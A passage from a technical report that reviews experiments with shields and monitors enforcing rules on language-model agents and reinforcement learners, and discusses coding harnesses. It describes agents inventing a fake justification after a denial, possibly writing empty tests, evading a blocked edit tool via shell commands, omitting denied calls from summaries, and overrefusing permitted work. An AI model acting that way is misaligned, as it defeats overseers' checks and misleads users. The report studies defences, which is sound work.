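| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five models and lowered it for the two Qwen models. Soft-block produced the lowest compliance for three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. (Elkoussy and Perez write that it was worst for four of the seven, but their own figures show three.)

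Soft-block lowered accuracy for every model. Block-and-warn raised average accuracy by about two percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. The other five models gave fewer correct answers. Elkoussy and Perez write that block-and-warn "helps most models on both compliance and accuracy", but their figures don't support the claim about accuracy.

The rules fall into six groups, two of which concern order, and block-and-warn improved compliance with both for all seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been solving nearly every task in the wrong order, and its pass rate on the overall sequence rose from 15.3% to 66.4%. But six of the seven models did worse on the rules about exact arguments, many of which are values the agent has to compute from earlier results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate on these fell from 96.1% to 76.2%.

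The interruptions may have caused those mistakes, since an agent that has to redo a blocked call has more intermediate results to keep track of. Elkoussy and Perez did not test this, and they say they can't yet explain when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

These results may not carry over to coding, because each rule set came from a single correct trace and so prescribed nearly every step. The four coding rules leave most of a session unconstrained, so a shield enforcing them would probably intervene much less often. The experiment is stronger evidence against enforcing a detailed procedure than against requiring an agent to read a file before editing it.

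### Customer-service and office tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Agent-C discards forbidden calls and has the model generate different ones. A typical sequencing rule requires the agent to identify a customer before looking up an order.

| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
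| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The proofs predict full compliance, so the success figures are more informative. They count a task as a success only if the agent also complied, so they don't show that Agent-C made the agents better at the underlying work. If both measures cover the same runs, most of the runs that Agent-C made compliant still failed. Sonnet's compliance rose by 22.6 points, but its success rate rose by only 3.4.

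The gains were larger for open-weight models, whose compliance averaged 37.8% without a guard. On retail tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded 25.5% of the time without a guard and 53.3% with Agent-C. It succeeded 37.4% of the time with AgentSpec, the system of triggered rules, and 9.6% with DynaGuard, the language model that judges each call. DynaGuard still raised the open-weight models' average compliance to 73.8%, so a guard can improve compliance while causing an agent to complete far fewer tasks. Kamath and colleagues write that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the state of the tools, such as the payment method on record for an order, so part of the gap between AgentSpec and Agent-C may come from what each language can express.

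Anand and colleagues use a stricter score for MENTOR, the shield that also suggests a permitted call: the chance that five runs of the same task all succeed. A run succeeds only if its trace passes the benchmark's checks on the procedure, so this score also merges compliance with success. Here are the results for two commercial models with the text version of MENTOR:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | With MENTOR |
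|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

MENTOR does better in all eight comparisons, but the standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Some results also differ between the paper's own tables by as much as many of the gains. Without a shield, Qwen3 scores 45% on Operations in the main results and 28% in a later comparison on the same 47 tasks. For Gemma 4 on Sneaky Sasquatch, the two figures are 23% and 42%.

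Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guards as well. One was Progent, in which a language model writes access rules during the run and ordinary code applies them. With Gemma 4 on Operations, the scores were:

| Guard | All five runs succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| DynaGuard | 28% |
| Progent | 47% |
| AgentSpec | 62% |
| MENTOR, token version | 57% |
| MENTOR, text version | 72% |

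AgentSpec is the fairest of these baselines because its rules came from the same translation loop as MENTOR's, so differences in rule quality affect the comparison less. It sometimes does as well as MENTOR. With Qwen3.6, the strongest of the four open-weight agents, single Operations runs succeeded 84% of the time under AgentSpec and 79% under MENTOR. A capable agent may need little more than the denial itself. Anand and colleagues left out Agent-C, which they say has no released code, although the Agent-C paper links to a repository.

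The figures above all come from a benchmark built by the same group. MENTOR's gains were even larger on SOPBench, a benchmark that other researchers built from customer-service procedures. Gemma 4 went from 33% to 80% on banking tasks and from 15% to 82% on healthcare tasks.

Anand and colleagues found that another benchmark, SOP-Bench, ignored the arguments of tool calls, so it could count incorrect work as successful. In 68% of the patient registrations it counted as successful for unshielded Qwen3, the agent had entered details that contradicted its earlier lookups. With MENTOR's text version, none of the successful runs had this problem.

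Xiao and colleagues tested their monitor ContrAgent on four benchmarks, but only SOPBench involved blocking calls in live runs. They report success on tasks that the procedure permits separately from safety on tasks that it forbids, which makes overblocking easy to see. These are averages over seven domains with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Success on permitted tasks | Safety on forbidden tasks |
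|---|---|---|
| Model never sees the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The agent that scored 32% had no rules to obey, so that figure does not measure disobedience. The agent with the procedure in its prompt is a fairer baseline. It was already quite safe, but it refused permitted work. On tasks with at least ten constraints, it completed only 18% of the permitted ones, while ContrAgent's success stayed at 77% or higher at every constraint level. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt, while ContrAgent kept it at 98%.

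The other three benchmarks used recorded behaviour, so they test detection rather than an agent's response to a block:

- **AgentDojo** contains attacks hidden in tool results. Over recorded runs from 22 models, ContrAgent's checks would have cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false alarms at 0.8%. A version with rules learned from the attacks reached 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks.
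- **R-Judge** contains records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its flags were correct.
- **τ²-bench** contains customer-service conversations. Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but never did so without breaking a rule at least once. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against combining a message to the user with a tool call. A score that requires zero violations can therefore say more about one minor rule than about the procedure as a whole.

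Agent-C, MENTOR and ContrAgent enforce ordering rules together with limits on arguments and amounts, and none of their live results isolates the effect of the ordering rules. AgentLTL therefore provides the clearest evidence about order, though only on synthetic tasks.

### Evidence from coding agents

Two experiments with coding agents are closer to the setting of this report, although neither enforces an order of actions. One varies whether the agent keeps a plan, and the other compares blocking a bad edit with reporting it.

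Fan and colleagues ran four models with and without planning. With planning on, the prompt asked for a plan first, and the harness added the current plan to the prompt again on every turn. With planning off, they removed these instructions and the `update_plan` tool. The results on SWE-Bench Verified were:

| Model | Solved, no plan | Solved, with plan | Cost per task, no plan | Cost per task, with plan | Runs without an edit, no plan | Runs without an edit, with plan |
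|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 | 68.6% | 27.8% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Having a plan helped the smallest model greatly, raising its median session length from 5 turns to 40. Without a plan, most of its runs ended before it had changed anything. The other three differences in success are not statistically significant.

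For the two strongest models, the main effect of planning was to cut costs by roughly 30%. Most of the saving came from less checking after the edits. Fan and colleagues regard the dropped checks as redundant, but the finishing rule, if enforced, would require at least one test run after the last edit.

The harness never blocked an edit for lack of a plan, so this experiment measures the effect of maintaining a plan, not of forcing the agent to write one first. The results suggest that a weak model that gives up early may benefit from the structure of a planning rule. For a strong model, the evidence shows no gain in solved issues, so the rule would have to be justified by cost or by a person's wish to review the plan.

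*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) directly compared blocking with feedback, using Claude Code to revise research papers. For every number it added or changed, the agent had to supply a short Python function that recomputes the value from the raw data. A program checked whether the printed number matched. This rule concerns the content of an edit, not the order of calls, but the experiment isolates the effect of blocking.

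They prepared 24 papers from eight repositories and planted 138 errors in them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper under seven conditions:

| Condition | Planted errors left per paper | Turns per paper | Refused calls per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Check available as a command | 2.96 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Random refusals without a check | 2.71 | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Audit by a stronger model at the end | 0.12 | 14.0 | 0 |
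| Feedback after each edit | 0 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Blocking each bad edit | 0 | 19.9 | 2.9 |
| Build inserts the computed number | 0 | 7.8 | 0 |

Feedback and blocking both removed every error, but blocking took more than twice as many turns because the agent had to retry the refused calls. Refusing calls without a check did little, so the useful part was the information the check returned. Leaving the agent to run the check itself was no better than having no check. An instruction in a rules file may likewise not be enough.

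Nguyen and Bagci tested whether an agent that resisted correction would need blocking by telling the writer agent to keep the paper's results at least as favourable as they were in the draft. The agent still corrected every planted error that made the paper's method look better, under both feedback and blocking.

Feedback could replace blocking for ordering rules where the missing step is still useful if done late. An agent can run the tests after an untested commit and then amend the commit, as long as nobody has pushed it. Reading a file after editing it may still reveal a mistake. A plan written after the edit is much less useful, and feedback can't undo a destructive command.

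The agent also added fewer numbers under the rule, which the error counts don't show. When reviewers asked for new analyses, it added about 31 numbers per paper without the rule, about 13 with feedback or blocking, and about 10 when the prompt merely stated the rule. Having to write a function for every number apparently discouraged the agent from adding more. A burdensome ordering rule might similarly discourage useful edits, and a compliance score would not show this.

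### How enforcement can harm the task

**Repeated blocked calls.** Stalling was the most common failure Anand and colleagues saw with other guards. In one flight-booking task, AgentSpec blocked a business-class request in 13 of 20 runs without naming an alternative, and the agent never booked a flight in 5 runs. DynaGuard explained its refusals, but its judge received only calls that had run. Because it had no record of earlier refusals, it kept giving the same explanation.

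The main remedy is to name a call that the agent can make instead, as MENTOR does. Small models don't always follow such advice. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to check an inventory before giving a patient food. The text version of MENTOR told it which call to make, but the model kept trying other calls and never treated the patient. The token version prevented the model from generating the forbidden call, and the agent completed the task. On SOPBench, however, Llama 3.1 did much better with the text version, scoring 76% on banking tasks against 43% with the token version.

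A harness can also detect repeated calls. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing calls. They kept this feature on throughout, so its effect is unknown. AgentLTL's override keeps an agent from getting stuck on a blocked call by letting the second identical call through, but it would also let an agent commit untested code by repeating the commit call. Such an override may be acceptable for a planning rule but not for a rule that blocks a destructive command.

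An agent can also learn from a denial which precondition to fake. In the same flight-booking task, when the booking tool rejected business class and gave an urgent business need as the requirement, unshielded agents often invented one. A coding agent that learns it needs a passing test could likewise write one that checks nothing.

MENTOR suggested an economy booking instead of naming the missing reason. Only one run still invented a reason, and the shield blocked it. Nguyen and Bagci saw no such evasion, although their agent could have rewritten the Python functions to return the wrong numbers. In their message, they told the agent to correct the number and never to change a function just to match the text. For the commit rule, a test pass would be harder to fake if the monitor accepted only passes from the project's own test command.

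**Early endings.** Under the same rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 78.6% correct answers with block-and-warn and 32.5% with soft-block. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the lower score to soft-block ending the run, which prevents the agent from recovering from a mistake. The two settings also differ in the override, but agents used it in only about 2% of cases, so it can explain little of the gap.

Refusing the call and letting the agent continue avoids this harm, but the agent may still give up on its own. In the healthcare tasks of SOPBench, success fell from 90% to 83% with ContrAgent because the agent didn't retry after receiving the block message, although it could have. A shield that also refuses the final message for a while, as MENTOR does, can help.

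A shield that ends a run partway through a change can leave the code broken, even if every completed edit obeyed the rules. For example, an agent renaming a function used in six files might be stopped after changing the definition and two of the callers. Elkoussy and Perez warn about this problem and note that their own tests used an environment that never needed a rollback.

A coding agent can work on a separate Git branch or in a disposable copy, and the harness can wait to merge the result until the whole task is complete. If the run ends early, the user's own copy stays intact. This protects only files, since discarding a branch does not reverse a database migration or a message to another service. A shield should check the conditions for procedures like these before the first irreversible step. None of these experiments measured how well either precaution works.

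A prescribed order may not suit the problem. Before enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of its answers right while mostly ignoring the prescribed sequence. Much of the disorder that the shield corrected had therefore been harmless. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models often break the order by batching calls they should make one at a time. In a coding session, reading three files in parallel is usually sensible, and a rule that forbade it would slow the agent down without any benefit.

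Letting an agent override a warning when it has a good reason does little to solve this, because the models, even those that had been doing well without enforcement, gave way to nearly every warning. It is safer to remove unnecessary order from the rule itself. If the user only wants tests run before a commit, the formula shouldn't also prescribe when to search or how to divide up the edits. This advice is an inference, since no experiment here compares a loose rule with a strict one on the same coding tasks.

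Enforcement increased the number of calls agents made. Under block-and-warn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about 6 more calls per run and Gemma-4-26B about 10 more. MENTOR's text version raised Gemma 4's calls per retail task from 2.6 to 5.2, and its token version raised them to 9.1. Some of the extra calls did work that the unshielded agent had wrongly skipped.

Anand and colleagues call MENTOR's added delay negligible, and most of their per-call timings support this. But on Operations, Qwen3.6 took 29 seconds per call with the text version, compared with 19 without a shield, and it made more calls. Multiplying the average time per call by the average number of calls gives about 183 seconds per task, compared with 95 without a shield. Calls were also slower with AgentSpec, at about 26 seconds, even though its checks are simple, so the model probably took longer to generate its responses. The language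 model that labels results for MENTOR cost at most 1.2 cents per task.

The checks take little time, so the best way to save time is to reduce denials. Also stating the rules in the prompt might prevent some denials, and should be safe with a short list. A long list is riskier, because agents given one in SOPBench refused work that the rules allowed. When the agent can still repair a violation, giving feedback after the call instead of denying it avoids the retry.

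An agent may not report a denied call, though the user may need to know about it. If the agent couldn't commit because the tests never passed, a summary that mentions only the patch is misleading.

The user could instruct the agent to report such refusals, but the harness can do so more reliably because the monitor already records them. The harness could attach a short list to the agent's final message, showing each refused call, the rule that blocked it, and any obligation still open when the run ended.

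## Evidence from reinforcement learning with shields

Researchers have studied shields for longer in reinforcement learning than in language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, called episodes, it adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. This program is usually called an agent, but this section calls it a learner to avoid confusion with a coding agent, whose model normally stays fixed while it works. A learner often finds out that an action is bad only by trying it, so it will break safety rules during training unless something stops it.

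### A rule and a rough model of the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues build their shield from two automata before training starts. One expresses the temporal-logic rule, and the other is a rough model of the environment that lists what might happen after each action but not how likely it is. In their water-tank example, the model contains little more than the possible rates of flow in and out. Together the two automata form a safety game with 602 states, from which a program computes the shield in less than a second.

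The model leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. Nobody has to know this in advance, because the learner discovers it from the rewards. The model must include every event that can happen, though it may also include some that never do. If the tank sprang a leak, the level could fall faster than the model allows, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

If the shield replaces unsafe actions instead of offering the learner only safe ones, the learner chooses one action but the environment responds to another. Someone then has to decide which action gets the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

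- The learner records a penalty for the action it chose and the real reward for the replacement. It can then learn to avoid the unsafe action without ever carrying it out.
- The learner records the real reward for the action it chose. Choosing the unsafe action then costs nothing, so the learner may keep choosing it.

Neither option guarantees that the final policy never chooses an unsafe action, so the shield has to stay on after training. The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the learner can update its estimates for several actions at once.

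As long as the environment behaves as the model allows, a shielded learner never breaks the rule and always has at least one action available. Alshiekh and colleagues also show that the shield and the environment together form an ordinary learning problem, so an algorithm that is certain to find the best policy in such problems will find the best one the shield permits. This holds only if the learner can observe the shield's state and the shield picks replacements with fixed probabilities. The first condition matters for ordering rules because a learner that couldn't tell whether the tests had passed since the last edit would see the same commit sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

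They tested shields on five tasks:

| Task | Rule | Learning with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | don't crash; don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | faster |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | don't hit the walls or a moving opponent | faster |
| Simulated car | don't hit the walls | faster |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out; with enough oxygen, don't surface before collecting a diver | about the same |
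| Water tank | don't overflow or run dry; hold each valve position for three seconds | much faster |

On the grids and in the car task, only the unshielded learners broke the rule, and the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded *Seaquest* player broke neither of its rules. Large penalties could not replace a shield on the 9×9 grid, where an unshielded learner that received them never reached the maximum reward. On the 15×9 grid, only one version of the learner found the best path. It ranked three actions and recorded no penalties for the ones that the shield replaced.

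Few of these rules concern order. The grid robots had to visit coloured regions in a set sequence, but Alshiekh and colleagues taught them the sequence through the reward and used the shield only for safety. The bomb and valve rules come closest to ordering rules because they depend on earlier steps.

By their own account, the main downside of the approach is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that no method can avoid this if the set of allowed actions depends on the state of the environment. They used an exact model in both grid experiments, so those results don't show how an approximate one affects learning.

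### When the results of an action are uncertain

If every action carries some risk, a shield that demands certainty may leave the learner with nothing to do. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in a two-player version of the game *Snake*. Each player steers a snake through corridors, collects apples and tries not to collide with the other snake. Before each crossing, the shield calculates the probability that each action leads to a collision within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the learner plays as safely as possible afterwards. It allows an action with risk v if

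δ · v ≤ v<sub>min</sub>

where v<sub>min</sub> is the risk of the safest action and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a 2% risk and δ is 0.5, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 4%. The safest action always passes this test, so the shield never blocks everything. In some experiments they used a fixed limit instead, usually 1%, and allowed the safest action if every action exceeded it.

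Earlier shields of this kind analysed every possible state in advance. This one analyses only the states that the game may soon reach, while the snake is moving along a corridor. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case, although the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a similar game, computing a shield in advance took about six hours for only ten steps.

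In the first experiment, a learner that trained with the shield and kept it won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for one that trained without it. The shield was still helping during those games, so the 96 wins don't show how much the learner itself had improved. In a later experiment, a learner whose shield had a 1% limit earned slightly less during training than one with a 50% limit, because the stricter shield kept it away from apples even when the risk was small.

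These calculations depend on accurate probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities from samples. If an action has not led to a certain bad result in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of that result's probability is zero, but the 95% confidence interval they use extends to 3.6%. Their shield assumes the worst probabilities within such intervals. It also tracks a budget, which is the probability of a violation still allowed for the rest of the run. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the learner's overall chance of breaking the rule stays below the chosen limit.

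The researchers compared this robust shield with a simpler one that treats the simple estimates as exact, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game. With small and moderate samples, agents using the simpler shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety. Agents using the robust shield met that level but earned less until more data was available. In one Pac-Man version, however, small samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the required level. Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured rates.

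Samples alone can't show that a result is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the possible results of each action are known or that every possible result has at least some minimum probability. A coding monitor has the same problem with shell commands, because a build script that has changed no source file in a hundred runs might still change one in the next.

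### When part of the state is hidden

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) studied learners that can't observe everything relevant to safety. Their shield tracks every state the system could be in, given the actions and observations so far. It allows an action only if the learner can still continue safely afterward, whichever of those states is the real one.

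A coding monitor could treat an unclear shell command in the same way. After `make`, it might be unable to determine whether a source file has changed. It would then track both possibilities, that the last test pass is still valid and that it has expired. Since a commit would break the rule if the pass had expired, the shield would block commits until the tests passed again.

This method doesn't need probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove that if a rule only forbids certain states, the model just has to include everything that can happen. If the rule also requires the learner to reach a goal, the model must include everything that can happen and nothing else. Even then, the shield can't force the learner to reach the goal. A learner that always gives every allowed action some chance of being chosen will reach it eventually, but there is no limit on how many steps that may take.

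Carr and colleagues also gave some learners the set of possible states without a shield. This sped up learning somewhat, but the learners still made unsafe choices, some even after training. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent would be to show it the monitor's state without blocking any calls.

### Shields that need no model in advance

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) reports tests of a shield designed for environments where no model is available. Shielded learners usually needed about as many episodes as unshielded ones to reach similar performance, though they needed fewer on some tasks, such as a water tank, and more on others, such as a grid world. Training with the shield usually took much more running time.

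Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, replaced the model with a list that a person writes by hand. The list says which actions are unsafe, or can't lead to the best result, in certain easily described states. In a driving task, for example, the shield rejects a right turn when the car is already far to the right, and turns it left by the same amount instead. They compared this with unshielded learning on three tasks:

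| Task | With the list | Without a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | learned in 200 episodes | not learned after 500 |
| Keeping a car in its lane | learned in 40 episodes | struggled to find a solution |
| *Flappy Bird*, a video game | learned in 1,550 episodes | learned in 1,750 |

The seemingly small saving on *Flappy Bird* amounted to more than 20 hours of training. Politowicz and colleagues considered only environments where each action has a single possible result. The shield also checks one action at a time and doesn't look ahead, so the car can enter a bend too fast and leave the road without ever taking a listed action.

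Hand-written lists of forbidden actions and the states in which they are forbidden resemble the ordering rules people write for coding agents. For example, "no edit without a plan" forbids editing when no plan exists.

Other shields adjust their influence during a run. The STARs shield for robots, for example, uses strategy templates to make useful actions more likely instead of prescribing them. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends these templates to games in which both players move at the same time. The method changes the probabilities of actions in response to the opponent's behaviour without losing the guarantee. Two coding agents in one directory also act at the same time, but to apply the method to them, someone would first have to describe their work as a game.

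### What learners do when the shield is gone

A shield can keep a learner safe without teaching it to behave safely. Könighofer and colleagues tested this by removing the shield from trained *Snake* players. Their rewards encouraged risky play, because a player could win by cutting off its opponent. Two of the four players trained with an "informed" shield, which also gave them a reward of −100 for every action it blocked. Each player then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

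| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

When players had no shield during play, the one trained without a shield did best. It had presumably crashed many times in training and learned what leads to a crash. Players trained with informed shields lacked this experience, and the shields' penalties made up for only part of it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for a move that might cause a crash several steps later is harder to learn from than the crash itself. When players had a shield during play, the training method hardly mattered. The researchers conclude that a learner trained with a shield also needs one after training.

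Politowicz and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they tested a shield of the type that Alshiekh and colleagues designed. On *Flappy Bird*, this shield prevented every unsafe action, but the learner never learned to play well. They call the shield a "crutch", and they also blame how the learner credited each reward to the action it had chosen, even if the shield had replaced that action. The comparison was not entirely fair to the older shield, because its rule in the pole-balancing task covered only the angle of the pole, although an episode also ends if the cart moves too far to one side.

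Carr and colleagues, by contrast, report that their learners stayed safe after the shield was gone, provided that it had been phased out gradually. A learner that keeps training while the shield intervenes less often can experience some of the consequences that the shield had prevented. The *Snake* players lost their shield all at once and had no further training. This may explain the different results, but the tasks and learning algorithms also differed.

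### Using the rule's score as a reward

A developer can reward a learner for following the rule instead of blocking actions. A reward needs no model of the environment, and it can cover obligations such as "test after every edit", which a shield cannot enforce by blocking single calls. However, the learner has to break the rule before training can penalize it, and nothing stops the trained model from breaking the rule again.

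Elkoussy and Perez used the AgentLTL score in this way to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with four billion parameters. The training set had 300 short tasks from 15 templates, each requiring between three and seven tool calls. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward for an attempt was

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e<sup>−d</sup>

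Here C is the compliance score and A scores the final answer, with 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The distance d measures how far the trace is from a correct reference trace. A missing call, an extra call or a call to the wrong tool adds 1 to d, and a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5.

Suppose an attempt satisfies 80% of the weighted rules, leaves out one call, passes the wrong arguments to another and ends with the wrong number. Its distance is 1.5, so its reward is 0.4 + 0.025 + 0.056, or about 0.48. A reward for correct answers alone would give this attempt the same score as one that did nothing right.

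Elkoussy and Perez then tested the model on tasks it had not seen. The last row of the table is the benchmark of longer procedures that they also used for their enforcement experiments:

| Test set | Tasks | Compliance before → after | Correct answers before → after | Calls per run before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training templates with new values | 83 | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 5.1 → 5.0 |
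| The same, with extra calls added | 100 | 0.619 → 0.769 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 6.2 → 5.6 |
| Two unseen templates | 39 | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 6.3 → 5.8 |
| Unfamiliar tool names | 39 | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 50.5 → 9.1 |

On the full benchmark, the trained model gave more correct answers than four of the seven much larger models did without enforcement. It also made far fewer calls than the untrained model, which had kept cycling through the tools without making progress. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 46.7% on benchmark templates that had no counterpart in training, which suggests that the model learned something more general than the training procedures.

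The model never solved the template that combines nested loops with branching. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the reward gives no useful signal if the model can't produce even part of a correct trace. A compliance of 0.775 means the average run still failed more than a fifth of the weighted rules.

The results come from one small model with artificial arithmetic tools, and Elkoussy and Perez don't know whether the method would work as well on larger models. The reward also combined the temporal-logic score with two terms that directly reward correct answers and similarity to a correct trace, so the gains can't be credited to the temporal-logic score alone.

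Using a score for training also makes mistakes in the rules more serious. If an empty call to `update_plan` makes `plan` true, a planning rule used as a reward will reinforce empty plans. A shield with the same fault would only let the empty plan through. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they did not study how errors in rules affect training.

### Building a rule into the training loss

Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to generate a run one token at a time. Their learners worked offline, which means that they learned from a fixed set of recorded runs and never tried out actions of their own. During training, the program samples complete runs from the network and uses the rule's automaton to estimate the share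 P that satisfies the rule. It then minimizes

L = α (−log P) + (1 − α) L<sub>data</sub>

The first term is zero if every sampled run satisfies the rule, and it grows as fewer do. The second term, L<sub>data</sub>, measures how badly the network predicts the recorded runs. The weight α sets the balance between them. An ordinary automaton only accepts or rejects a run, and the training algorithm can't work out from that how to improve the network. Ansarifard and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic version, in which a small change to the network produces a small change in P.

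They tested two network designs on a small grid with bombs and goals. One rule was `G ¬bomb`, and the other was `G ¬bomb ∧ F goal`. The second is not a safety rule, because a run that avoids the bombs could still reach the goal later. These are the shares of runs that satisfied each rule, with the best value of α in brackets:

| Network | Rule | Without the rule term | With the rule term |
|---|---|---|---|
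| Decision Transformer | avoid bombs | 0% | 100% (0.8) |
| Decision Transformer | avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0% | 100% (0.8) |
| Trajectory Transformer | avoid bombs | 35.3% | 49.9% (0.8) |
| Trajectory Transformer | avoid bombs and reach a goal | 1.8% | 4.7% (0.1) |

The Decision Transformer was very sensitive to α. It hit a bomb in every run at values up to 0.4. At 0.6, it satisfied the first rule by avoiding the bombs, but never reached a goal. It did both only at 0.8. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less and still hit bombs in 47.0% of runs at its best setting for the first rule. Ansarifard and colleagues can't yet explain the difference.

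A coding model also generates its calls token by token, so a similar loss might work for it. However, the rules about tests depend on results from the test runner. To sample complete runs, the training program would have to run the tests each time or have a model predict their outcome.

### How much carries over to coding agents

The learners in these experiments mostly chose from a short, fixed list of actions, such as four directions of movement, so a shield could easily offer only the safe ones. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this kind of shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a restricted list. A shield that corrects actions after the learner chooses them works with any algorithm but may bias learning. A coding harness can't list every safe shell command, so it usually has to check a call after the model has written it.

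A fixed list of actions also makes a shield hard to evade. A grid robot that can't move north has no other way to hit the wall above it, but a coding agent that is barred from using `edit_file` can try to edit the file with `sed`. We can therefore expect coding agents to match the shielded experiments, which had no violations, only if the monitor recognizes every way of performing the forbidden action.

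Needing a model of the environment is less of a problem in coding, because the planning, reading and commit rules don't require one. For a requirement that depends on results, such as ending every run with a commit, a developer might use past sessions to estimate how often tests pass. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show how a shield can fail if it treats such an estimate as exact.

Shields in simulations often have better information than a coding monitor would. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, but Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield's inputs, such as the oxygen level, directly from the simulator. A coding monitor has to infer many of its propositions from commands and their output. It can track several possible states, as the shield of Carr and colleagues does, but it will then block more harmless calls.

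The results on learning speed are the least applicable to coding agents. The players in the table of *Snake* results trained for 270,000 steps, while a coding agent may have only a few actions refused in a session, and those refusals don't change its model. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on learning, so it still applies if the labels are right. The closest match to a coding agent is the *Snake* player that received a shield only after training. It won 913 games with the shield and 870 without it, so a shield can help a fixed policy that was trained without one.

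Unlike the *Snake* player, a coding agent can also read the harness's reason for a refusal and respond to it in its next call. The shields described here only removed or replaced actions, sometimes adding a penalty, so these experiments can't show how well an agent responds to a written refusal. That has to be measured with language models.

The evidence applies more directly if a developer trains a coding model by reinforcement learning inside a harness that enforces order. A model that has always trained with a block on editing unread files might not learn to read files first on its own. It could then do worse in a harness without the block, as the *Snake* players did without their shield. The developer could switch the block off in some training runs and lower the reward for violations instead, using disposable copies of the repository so that bad edits do no harm. Testing the finished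 model without the block would also be sensible before anyone uses it in another harness.
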